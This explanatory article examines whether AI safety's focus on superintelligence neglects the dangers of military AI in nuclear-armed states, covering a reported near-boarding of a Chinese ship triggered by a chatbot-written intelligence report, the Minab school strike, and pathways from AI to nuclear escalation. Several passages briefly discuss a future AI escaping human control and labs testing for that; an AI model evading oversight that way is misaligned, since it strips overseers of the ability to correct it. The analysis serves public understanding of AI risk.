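# Does AI safety's focus on superintelligence neglect the dangers of AI in nuclear-armed militaries?

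## What the dispute is about

People who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe disagree about which danger deserves the most effort. Many of them work on superintelligence, a still-hypothetical AI that would far surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task. Critics of this focus say it has led people to neglect the fallible AI that the armed forces of nuclear states already use. They argue that a mistake there could help start a war.

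Both dangers were in the news in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Ten days later Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had made with AI. Their account relies on four anonymous sources. AFP covered both the warnings and the ship incident in one story, published by The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and by the end of the month critics were asking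 why the extinction warnings had drawn so much more attention than the incident.

### The AI safety community and its focus

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, laboratories, charities, funders and campaigners working to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some members work at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Others work at nonprofits like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

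Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the community's roots to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, the study of how to steer machines. The sceptical history in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and continues to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about AI's dangers.

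The argument for focusing on superintelligence is roughly that a machine pursues whatever goal its makers have managed to give it, which may differ from the one they wanted because human wishes are hard to specify exactly. Researchers call this the control problem, or the alignment problem. People can notice and correct the difference in a weak system, but they may get no chance to do so in a system that plans better than they do. Two ideas from moral philosophy make this concern more pressing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and effort, and longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily on what we do now. Both treat extinction as especially bad because it takes away every later generation as well as the present one. Bristow and colleagues warn that this picture is partly a stereotype, and plenty of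 people who fear a loss of control over AI hold neither view.

The fear is about machines that do not exist yet. Hubinger called the risk from present models low in the same post in which he gave his 10 percent figure, and Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. So the two sides are mostly talking about different machines, and someone can think today's chatbots are unreliable without contradicting Hubinger.

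They are often talking about different disasters too. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover. A superintelligence that escaped control is the standard example of an existential risk. Nuclear war is harder to classify. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the ship incident could have led to the extinction of the species. This assumes a lot: that the boarding would have led to fighting, that the fighting would have gone nuclear, and that nobody would have survived the aftermath. If some people had survived and been able to rebuild, the war would have been a global catastrophe instead.

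The difference matters because people on both sides compare risks by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In an invented example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected loss of 8 million lives. A 1-in-100 chance of killing 1 billion has an expected loss of 10 million, which is slightly worse. But if the loss includes everyone who would have been born had humanity survived, the extinction risk is far worse, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger is greater.

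### Military AI and the path to a nuclear order

Present-day military AI is AI that armed forces already use or are now introducing. In the United States, it covers intelligence analysis, target selection, budgeting, logistics and supply chains, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Much of this is decision support, meaning software that informs or advises a human who keeps the authority to decide. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The chatbot in the ship incident was a simple form of decision support that misidentified some cargo, and armed personnel believed the result.

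Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one reason a human in charge may not be much of a safeguard. A bad decision can also lead to what strategists call inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows worse, possibly to the point of nuclear use, though no side intended it.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea, and Israel, whose government neither confirms nor denies having them. Each needs some form of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, lists five functions of NC3 under American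 doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision.

In a crisis, the path from sensor to launch order runs roughly as follows. Satellites and radars detect what looks like a missile launch. Officers at a warning centre judge whether it is real and where it is heading. They send their assessment to the head of state and the military advisers, who review options that planners drew up long before. If the leader orders a strike, an authenticated message goes out to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. Some plans provide for launch on warning, in which the leader fires before the incoming warheads land. Shanahan notes that there may then be only minutes for the whole process. In other crises, leaders might have days or weeks.

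In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought it all but certain that AI would enter the systems around them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and an uncounted number of ordinary networks, sensors and intelligence tools feed into them or could do so. Shanahan's examples of AI in these surrounding systems include the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme dating from 2017, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission. A leader might act on an assessment without knowing that AI had shaped it. Most people who hear "AI and nuclear weapons" picture AI in the launch decision, but a promise to keep it out of that decision would still allow it to influence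 leaders through such assessments.

### Two questions that people run together

The ranking question is which of the two risks is greater, or which more deserves additional effort. These can have different answers. If a thousand people already work on the larger risk and ten on the smaller, the next recruit might do more good on the smaller. The crowding-out question is whether attention, money or legislation devoted to one risk reduces what the other receives. The answer depends on how newspapers, funders and legislatures behave, so estimates of the size of either risk can't settle it.

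Suppose Anna, who studies arms control, ranks military AI first because she thinks a false report during a crisis is more likely to lead to mass death than a superintelligence is. She still doesn't think attention to superintelligence crowds out attention to military AI. Her grants come from a foundation that has never paid for work on superintelligence, and more politicians have returned her calls since the extinction warnings. Ben, who ranks superintelligence first, thinks the crowding out is real. He works for a legislator who has time for one AI bill this year, and he has seen a bill on military AI dropped from the calendar to make room for one on superintelligence, which he doesn't regret.

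The full complaint is that a focus on superintelligence wrongly takes money or attention away from the military danger. It holds only if both Anna's ranking and Ben's observation are correct. If no money or attention has moved, military AI may still get too little effort, but the focus on superintelligence isn't the cause. And if superintelligence was the better use of whatever did move, the shift was sensible. A weaker complaint is that members of the AI safety community would do more good if they worked on military AI themselves. This depends only on the ranking, and it can be true even if nobody outside the community has lost funding or press coverage.

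### What "neglect" can mean

Critics use the word "neglect" for at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Critics who allege neglect sometimes mean that the military danger gets too little attention. Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* cites a survey in which 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in its war on Iran, and about four in ten had heard nothing. That is low awareness of a new technology used in a war that was under way. But the survey doesn't show that a focus on superintelligence was the cause, since people can be ignorant of military matters for many reasons, including secrecy.

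By "neglect", critics sometimes mean too little money or too few skilled people. Bristow and colleagues record a complaint that work on existential risk draws funding and researchers away from present harms, and that its advocates are better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. They also record that the other side disputes whether the imbalance exists. Grant records and staff numbers, unlike headlines, could test this claim. Anyone testing it would have to decide whose money to count, because governments and arms-control institutes also pay for work on nuclear danger, and an AI safety funder might reasonably leave it to them.

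Sometimes the complaint is about the word "safety" itself. Bristow and colleagues object to using it only for risks of extinction, because this implies that a biased system used by the police, for example, is not a safety issue for the people it harms. The same objection can apply to military AI. A company might test whether its model can escape human control and publish the results as its safety work, but class a soldier's misplaced trust in the same model as "customer use" and not test for it. The company's definition of safety would then exclude military AI even if the subject were well known and well funded.

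### From the 2023 quarrel to the nuclear complaint

Critics were already complaining in 2023 that concern about future AI drew attention away from present harms. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. A group of researchers objected that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms that the AI industry was already causing. Later that year the editors of *Nature* took up the objection in an editorial, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

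Huw Price, a philosopher who had helped to run a Cambridge centre on existential risk, replied to the editors in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The title refers to the principle that the larger the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price thought the editors had dismissed a warning from leading scientists without the expertise to know it was wrong. He also questioned the need to choose between near and distant risks, since sound regulation of AI would have to deal with both. His principle is a good argument against ignoring superintelligence, but it gives no reason to rank superintelligence above nuclear war, which could also do enormous damage and so should also be taken seriously even if it is unlikely.

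The present harms under debate in 2023 were mostly problems such as discrimination, the mistreatment of workers and environmental damage. In Bristow and colleagues' list of grievances, nuclear weapons appear as an analogy that critics say the AI safety side draws badly. Meanwhile, specialists in nuclear policy were studying how AI might affect nuclear decisions, and by 2025 Shanahan was warning that chatbots used outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could influence the assessments that reach a leader.

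The ship story brought these strands together. CNN itself, as Ynet retells it, contrasted runaway AI with the more immediate danger of people making momentous decisions on false information. Biddle complained that few people were asking the US Department of Defense whether AI might end humanity. In early October Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, a computer scientist and a linguist who had both criticised the pause letter in 2023, argued in the *Guardian* that policymakers were fixing on a hypothetical superintelligence and overlooking unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. The summary of their article in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) describes the incident as not yet independently verified. (It also took place in the spring, whatever the headline suggests.)

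When critics of AI safety began citing nuclear war, the argument changed more than they tend to admit. In 2023 the two sides differed partly over values. Bristow and colleagues describe the AI safety community as broadly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and its critics as putting first those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Critics who point to nuclear war are counting deaths on a vast scale, as the AI safety community does, so the two sides can argue about the probabilities of similar harms. But this argument lacks an advantage the critics had in 2023, when the discrimination they cited had already happened to identifiable people. No AI error has yet started a nuclear war, so anyone who puts a probability on one is forecasting, as Hubinger is.

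### The main positions

Gebru, Bender, Biddle and other critics hold that the danger lies in people trusting unreliable software with grave decisions today, and that talk of superintelligence distracts from it. Coxon, Hubinger and others who consider superintelligence the greater danger answer that present models cannot end humanity, that a self-improving successor might, and that nobody yet has a plan for controlling one. Others treat the two dangers as one problem because rivalry between states and companies worsens both and the rules needed for each overlap. Some critics think attention and money are limited, so work on superintelligence takes them away from present dangers, while Price thinks a field that handled near and distant risks together would waste less of both. Shanahan grants that AI might lower nuclear risk in some uses, such as early warning, but expects the dangers of faster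 decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the gains.

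## Military AI errors and uses in nuclear-armed states, 2025 to 2026

Much of the public evidence on how military AI fails comes from two errors in the American war with Iran. In one, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had made with a chatbot. In the other, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a school on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Both accounts rest mainly on anonymous officials. The public knows much less about AI in the armed forces of other nuclear states, or in any state's nuclear forces.

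### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was examining intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) and open-source information, including details from the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The story comes from a report by Lillis and Cohen, which the other outlets retold.

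Next, the analyst had AI rewrite this answer as a standard-format intelligence report, which went out across the military. This second step may have done as much damage as the first, because a formatted report looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the evidence, while anyone reading an answer in a chat window knows where it came from. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated the document as regular intelligence and learned that AI had helped produce it only when they reviewed it shortly before the operation.

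Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it while military aircraft were in the air. Officials then examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

Nobody has named the officials who caught the error or explained what made them look. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or on whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake. So it's unclear whether a routine check belatedly worked or somebody happened to be suspicious. A routine check would be more likely than chance suspicion to catch the next such report.

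CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference may be small, since The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a former senior US official who described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying, which is a more serious gap. The chatbot might have invented a detail that appeared nowhere in the evidence, which would be a failure peculiar to chatbots. Or the manifest might have listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, which a tired human analyst could also have misjudged.

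#### What rests on unnamed sources

The specific details of the incident all come from unnamed sources. The government has released no document, and no official has described the incident on the record. News reports also differ on how many people gave the two quotations that made the story famous, "entirely false" and "almost started a war". NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, a wire story, attributes both to one source, while the Indian Express attributes them to two.

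The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the story to The Daily Beast, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

Four sources are reasonable evidence that the military nearly boarded a ship because of a bad report, but weaker evidence of how close the two countries came to fighting, because that is a judgement a source may get wrong or exaggerate. Some retellings also exaggerate. For example, TechRadar's headline refers to nuclear arms on board rather than "components" of a weapons programme.

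One source also told CNN that similar hallucinations, in which a model produces false statements in a confident tone, had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Intelligence officials said that the rush to adopt AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share reports faster, and others worried about colleagues who relied on AI answers without checking the underlying material. These accounts are plausible, but nobody has published a count of the errors or of the reports that analysts have written with AI. Because analysts also made serious mistakes before chatbots existed, it's impossible to say without both figures whether AI has made American intelligence less reliable overall.

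### Did it "almost start a war"?

The officials stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. For the incident to have ended in nuclear use, all of the following would have had to happen:

1. The officials miss the error, and the boarding goes ahead.
2. The boarding turns violent, or China's leaders treat even a peaceful boarding as an attack on their country.
3. China responds with force, rather than with a protest, trade penalties or the detention of an American ship.
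4. The United States strikes back, and the fighting spreads beyond the place where it began.
5. Neither government finds a way to stop while the war is still conventional.
6. A leader who fears losing the war, or losing the nuclear forces themselves, orders a nuclear strike, and the crews carry it out.

To have "almost started a war", as the anonymous source put it, an incident must have gone through the first four steps. The extinction that Biddle had in mind would require all six, followed by a war that nobody survives.

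Suppose the boarding had gone ahead, leaving five steps to nuclear use. If each step had a 1-in-10 chance of following from the one before, the chance of nuclear use would have been 1 in 100,000. If each had a 1-in-3 chance, it would have been about 1 in 240. These numbers are invented, and nobody has data that would favour one over the other. But modest disagreements about each step can lead to estimates of the overall risk that differ by a factor of hundreds.

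Two earlier incidents give some reason to doubt the more alarming figure. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. China angrily demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government blamed the error partly on outdated maps. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the two governments eventually agreed on compensation. In both cases a false belief led to more serious action than it did in 2026, but the dispute stayed diplomatic.

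Neither case is conclusive. China's navy is far stronger than it was in the 1990s, and in 2026 the United States was already at war in the region where the ship was sailing. Ship seizures had also become fairly common. The Washington Times reported during the conflict that the US Navy had stopped another Iranian-linked tanker as the two countries traded seizures near the strait and in the Indo-Pacific. These seizures suggest that governments can tolerate such incidents, but Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already an enemy, so its response is weak evidence of what China would have done.

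Good evidence supports the claim that an AI error almost led to an armed boarding. Whether the boarding would have led to a war is a guess, but someone who thinks war was unlikely could still find the incident alarming because the possible harm was so great.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

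The US military's Central Command, which carried out the strike, began an investigation in March but has not published the results. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials directly involved in the investigation described an accumulation of small failures and several missed chances to prevent the strike. They listed an order for an overwhelming air assault that left little time to finalise targets, gaps in the information about the site, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and "overreliance" on AI. They also said the investigation had been all but complete for several months. A Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation and declined to comment further. The military also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed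 intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

The mistake about the building was years old. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but a wall had since separated the two and the school operated openly. Satellite images showed construction and other changes going back nearly a decade. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019 but entered the warning in a system not connected to the authoritative targeting database, so the people preparing the strike never received it.

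AI was first used at the next stage, when Central Command turned to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir made and which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, a speaker who had written a book on Maven said it began as an idea for a kind of Google Earth for war, in which an officer could click a white dot on the map to get a target's coordinates. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to list proposed targets and check that each one suited the aims of the operation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the review, who told Bloomberg that much of this work took minutes with Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds on average.

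Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. Palantir says that others are responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame.

Both statements may well be true. Automation bias usually means believing a wrong answer that a machine has given. At Minab, if the officials are right, people trusted the software to perform a check that it was not performing, and they took the lack of a warning about the school as approval. The software could have worked as its makers intended and still have contributed to the deaths. The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike,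 might have made up for the missing check, but nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

It is hard to say how much AI was to blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an earlier account of the investigation, identified the central failures as the analyst's missed note and the systems that did not share data. Both could have occurred with paper files. Without Maven, the stale entry would still have been in the database, and a hurried planner might have chosen the same building. But planners might also have prepared fewer targets in the time they had and spent longer on each. The officials' account supports the claim that AI contributed to the strike, but not that AI caused it, let alone that a machine chose to bomb a school. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian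 drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. On the published evidence, however, Maven was used to support decisions, and people made the decision to fire.

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that better AI could prevent such errors. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck old intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, including inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. If this is right, Maven might now catch a school like the one it missed in February. However, the claim comes from a single anonymous source, and "some anomalies" could mean anything from clerical errors to hospitals wrongly listed as targets.

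In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because it was indiscriminate. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Minab is strong evidence that misplaced trust in military AI can have terrible results. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A similar mistake about a building in China or Russia would have been far more dangerous.

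### How far AI has spread through the American forces

The cases of the school and the ship were early results of a very fast expansion in the military's use of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up that expansion and remove what he called bureaucratic barriers. The plan is to give advanced AI tools to the department's three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels". The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI service, within five months. Most of that use may well be office work, and the total doesn't separate out the users who were writing intelligence reports.

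Maven has also spread. The author said in the Carnegie Endowment discussion that "every single combatant command has it". These commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a particular function, such as special operations.

Rules for these AI tools have lagged behind their use. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different systems under different safeguards, with no single standard for checking what AI produces. One source familiar with current policy said there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop, where a person must approve the machine's suggestion before anything happens, would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. In the ship incident, people approved the suggestions at every stage, from the analyst to the officers who sent the aircraft up.

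Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in KSL NewsRadio's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* that the public often underestimates how cautiously the American military approaches new technology. She argued that commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes not hitting the wrong target or their own side. This is a convincing reason to expect some restraint from a commander who has time to test a tool. But at Minab, by the officials' account, the order to strike so many targets so quickly took much of that time away.

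### India and Pakistan

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the clearest recent case of two nuclear states fighting each other directly. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India struck targets in Pakistan, and the fighting lasted four days.

India and Pakistan had been preparing to use military AI for years. India created a Defence AI Council in 2019 and exhibited 75 AI products for its forces in 2022. The Pakistan Air Force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020. These steps show that both governments wanted military AI, but exhibited products may never reach units in the field.

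India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones over their border in May 2025. The drones alone don't prove that AI has become part of South Asian warfare, although commentators often cite them as proof. A pilot can steer a drone remotely, or it can fly to coordinates entered before launch. Even a loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target, may simply follow a radar signal using rules that engineers wrote long ago. Showing that AI chose or recognised the targets would require details of the software, which neither country has made public.

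Indian officers have since said that the army used AI during the fighting to combine sensor data and help identify targets. This is quite likely, since the United States and others use AI for the same tasks. But the officers were describing their own side's success, and outsiders cannot check how well the tools worked or whether they changed any decision. There is even less evidence that Pakistan used AI in targeting.

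The best-documented use of AI in the conflict between India and Pakistan was forgery. A doctored video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets reported the supposed admission before fact-checkers traced the footage to an older press conference. Much of the other false material did not involve AI, including video game clips and pictures of other wars that people passed off as scenes from this one. There is no public evidence that a leader in either country acted on a forgery, but a fake that fools newsrooms could add to the pressure on a government in a short crisis.

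The May 2025 conflict gives critics a weaker example than the ship does. Two nuclear states fought while AI was present in some of their tools and in the news, but no AI error is known to have brought them closer to nuclear use.

### Inside the nuclear forces

Analysts appear to disagree about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear forces. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses are a lower priority than other uses in the Pentagon's work on AI. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wrote that integration is under way.

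Both statements can be true, because taking a back seat is about priority and being under way is about direction. The Pentagon is giving chatbots to three million people, but it can move far more slowly and carefully with its nuclear systems. Integration can still be under way there, even if it is slow and has a small budget.

The answer also depends on whether one counts only nuclear command and control (NC3) as part of the nuclear forces or also includes the ordinary systems around it, a distinction Shanahan draws. The public record contains no examples of AI in the launch decision itself, but it contains a good deal of AI in tools that could shape a leader's view of a crisis.

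US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, is a combatant command. If every combatant command has the AI system Maven, then Strategic Command has it too. It would then have AI at its headquarters, but would not necessarily use it to plan nuclear strikes, because it also needs ordinary intelligence, maps and logistics.

Nuclear-armed states were interested in nuclear uses of AI before today's chatbots spread through the ranks. The US State Department asked CNA, a research organisation in Virginia, to study how AI could affect nuclear risks. In the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) described how the United States, Russia and China were already using AI in nuclear operations. They thought all three would probably look for more uses as they competed for an advantage.

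More recent evidence is patchy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) compared AI in the nuclear postures and systems of China, India and the United States, but did not cover Pakistan. Official documents leave much unclear, so its researchers also drew on technical journals, press coverage and industry reports. They found that AI enhances the networks China's forces use to gather intelligence, watch for threats and pass on orders. They also tried to identify where each state might be keeping a human in control, but had to infer some of these points from the same indirect material. An article in a Chinese technical journal, for example, may describe a working system, a prototype or something an engineer hopes to build.

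Even a firm rule that a human must decide may protect less than it appears to. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts after its science advisers became concerned that a human in the loop was necessary but might not be sufficient, because AI and other new technologies could make information unreliable before it reached the person deciding. The ship incident is a small, non-nuclear example. The people preparing to board the ship kept full authority over the operation, but they were relying on a false cargo list until someone looked at the report again.

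Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, where officials talk to reporters, members of Congress demand answers, and some mistakes become public within months. If a Chinese or Russian analyst made the same mistake with a chatbot, the press would be much less likely to report it. The lack of known incidents in those countries is therefore weak evidence that they are using AI more safely.

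## How present-day AI could make nuclear war more likely

Nobody has yet traced a nuclear near-miss to AI. The case that present-day AI makes nuclear war more likely therefore rests on ways software might mislead, rush or frighten the people who control the weapons. Some of these risks already existed with Cold War computers. Others depend on chatbots, forged video or machine vision, and the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments and analogies.

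Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe six pathways from AI to nuclear escalation:

1. A state lets AI authorise a launch, or lets it draw up target lists after a launch order without human supervision.
2. AI speeds up a conflict, so people have less time to decide. An exaggerated belief about an enemy's AI can have the same effect.
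3. AI fails in a system on the edge of nuclear command and control (NC3), such as an electrical grid or an intelligence network.
4. AI corrupts the information on which leaders and the public rely.
5. An attacker uses AI to break into NC3 itself.
6. AI elsewhere in the armed forces upsets the nuclear balance, for instance by helping one side to find the other's submarines.

A state might take one of these pathways on purpose because AI has given it an advantage. But a war could also start without that intention. Leaders might act on false information, as the people preparing to board the Chinese ship did. A third party might trick two states into fighting each other. Or a series of human and machine failures might end in a launch that nobody had properly decided on.

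### False alarms and false confirmation

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, when a real first strike would have used far more. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that the next officer in Petrov's position may trust the computer.

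Petrov's doubt made statistical sense too. Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an excellent sensor will be false. In an invented example, suppose that the chance of an attack being under way when the sensor takes a reading is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. A million readings would include about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of an attack at 99 in 1,099, or about 9 percent:

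(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

Now suppose an AI tool summarizes the same sensor data and concludes that an attack is probably under way. The summary adds no evidence, but it comes from a different office and in different words, so the officer mistakes it for a second source, independent of the sensor and just as reliable. A real second source of that quality would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and only about 1 of the 1,000 false alarms. The officer would therefore put the chance of an attack at 98 in 99, or about 99 percent, although it is still 9 percent.

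An independent sensor might also have raised no alarm, which would have lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent. A summary of the first sensor's data can't correct the estimate in this way, because it repeats any mistake the sensor made.

This kind of double counting is older than AI, since analysts can quote one another's reports until one source looks like several. AI makes it easier because a tool can produce any number of fluent reports from one piece of data.

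Automation bias makes the problem worse. Someone who suspects that a summary is only a copy can check the sensor data, but people who trust the software are less likely to do so. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, describes an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from those of a real expert. Warning officers are specialists who train for false alarms, so they may well do better. However, they could find a modern system harder to question than Petrov found his. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that machine learning systems, which infer patterns from examples, are more opaque than systems that follow fixed rules. They add that there is little real data on nuclear war for such systems to learn from.

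### How AI could improve warning

Schwartz and Horowitz report that optimists think AI could make early warning more accurate by processing information more efficiently. It might also search a country's own command systems for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. Faster processing could give leaders a few more minutes to think.

If AI cut the invented sensor's false alarms from 1 in 1,000 readings to 1 in 10,000 while detecting just as many attacks, a million readings would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. There would be far fewer chances for a mistake to end in war.

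However, with so few false alarms, about half of all alarms would be real, and the remaining false ones would be harder to dismiss. A reckless leader might fire whenever the chance of an attack seemed higher than 30 percent. This leader would never fire on the old sensor's alarm alone, because it means only a 9 percent chance, but would fire on every alarm from the new one, including the false ones. A better sensor lowers the risk only if leaders keep asking for confirmation as it improves.

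It would also be hard to prove that the new sensor worked. Engineers could measure its false alarms on ordinary days, but they could only use simulations and test launches to check whether it detects attacks, and these may look quite different from a real attack. Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI would help less against an enemy with a small arsenal, since there would be less data to process. Nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in taking humans out of decisions about nuclear use.

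### Decisions under pressure

When one side's software speeds up its planning and targeting, the other side has to respond sooner or accept a disadvantage. Schwartz and Horowitz cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. The trading programs had authority to buy and sell, whereas no state is known to have given its warning software authority to fire. The analogy therefore fits best where people approve the software's suggestions without much thought.

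In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue that current AI could trigger a war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up spirals of escalation, and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. They build on their earlier chapter on nuclear decisions (Slovic and Lin, 2020), in which they wrote that fast, intuitive reactions dominate human thinking. These reactions serve people well in most of life but may be the worst way to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

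Quist's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* highlights two previously identified psychological weaknesses. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. A president might feel no worse about an option that kills two million people than about one that kills two hundred thousand. The other is the prominence effect. When two aims conflict, people tend to choose the option that best serves the aim that is easier to defend, even if they sincerely value the other. A leader who cares about foreign civilians may still choose the strike that best protects the nation, because no one will demand an explanation for putting national security first.

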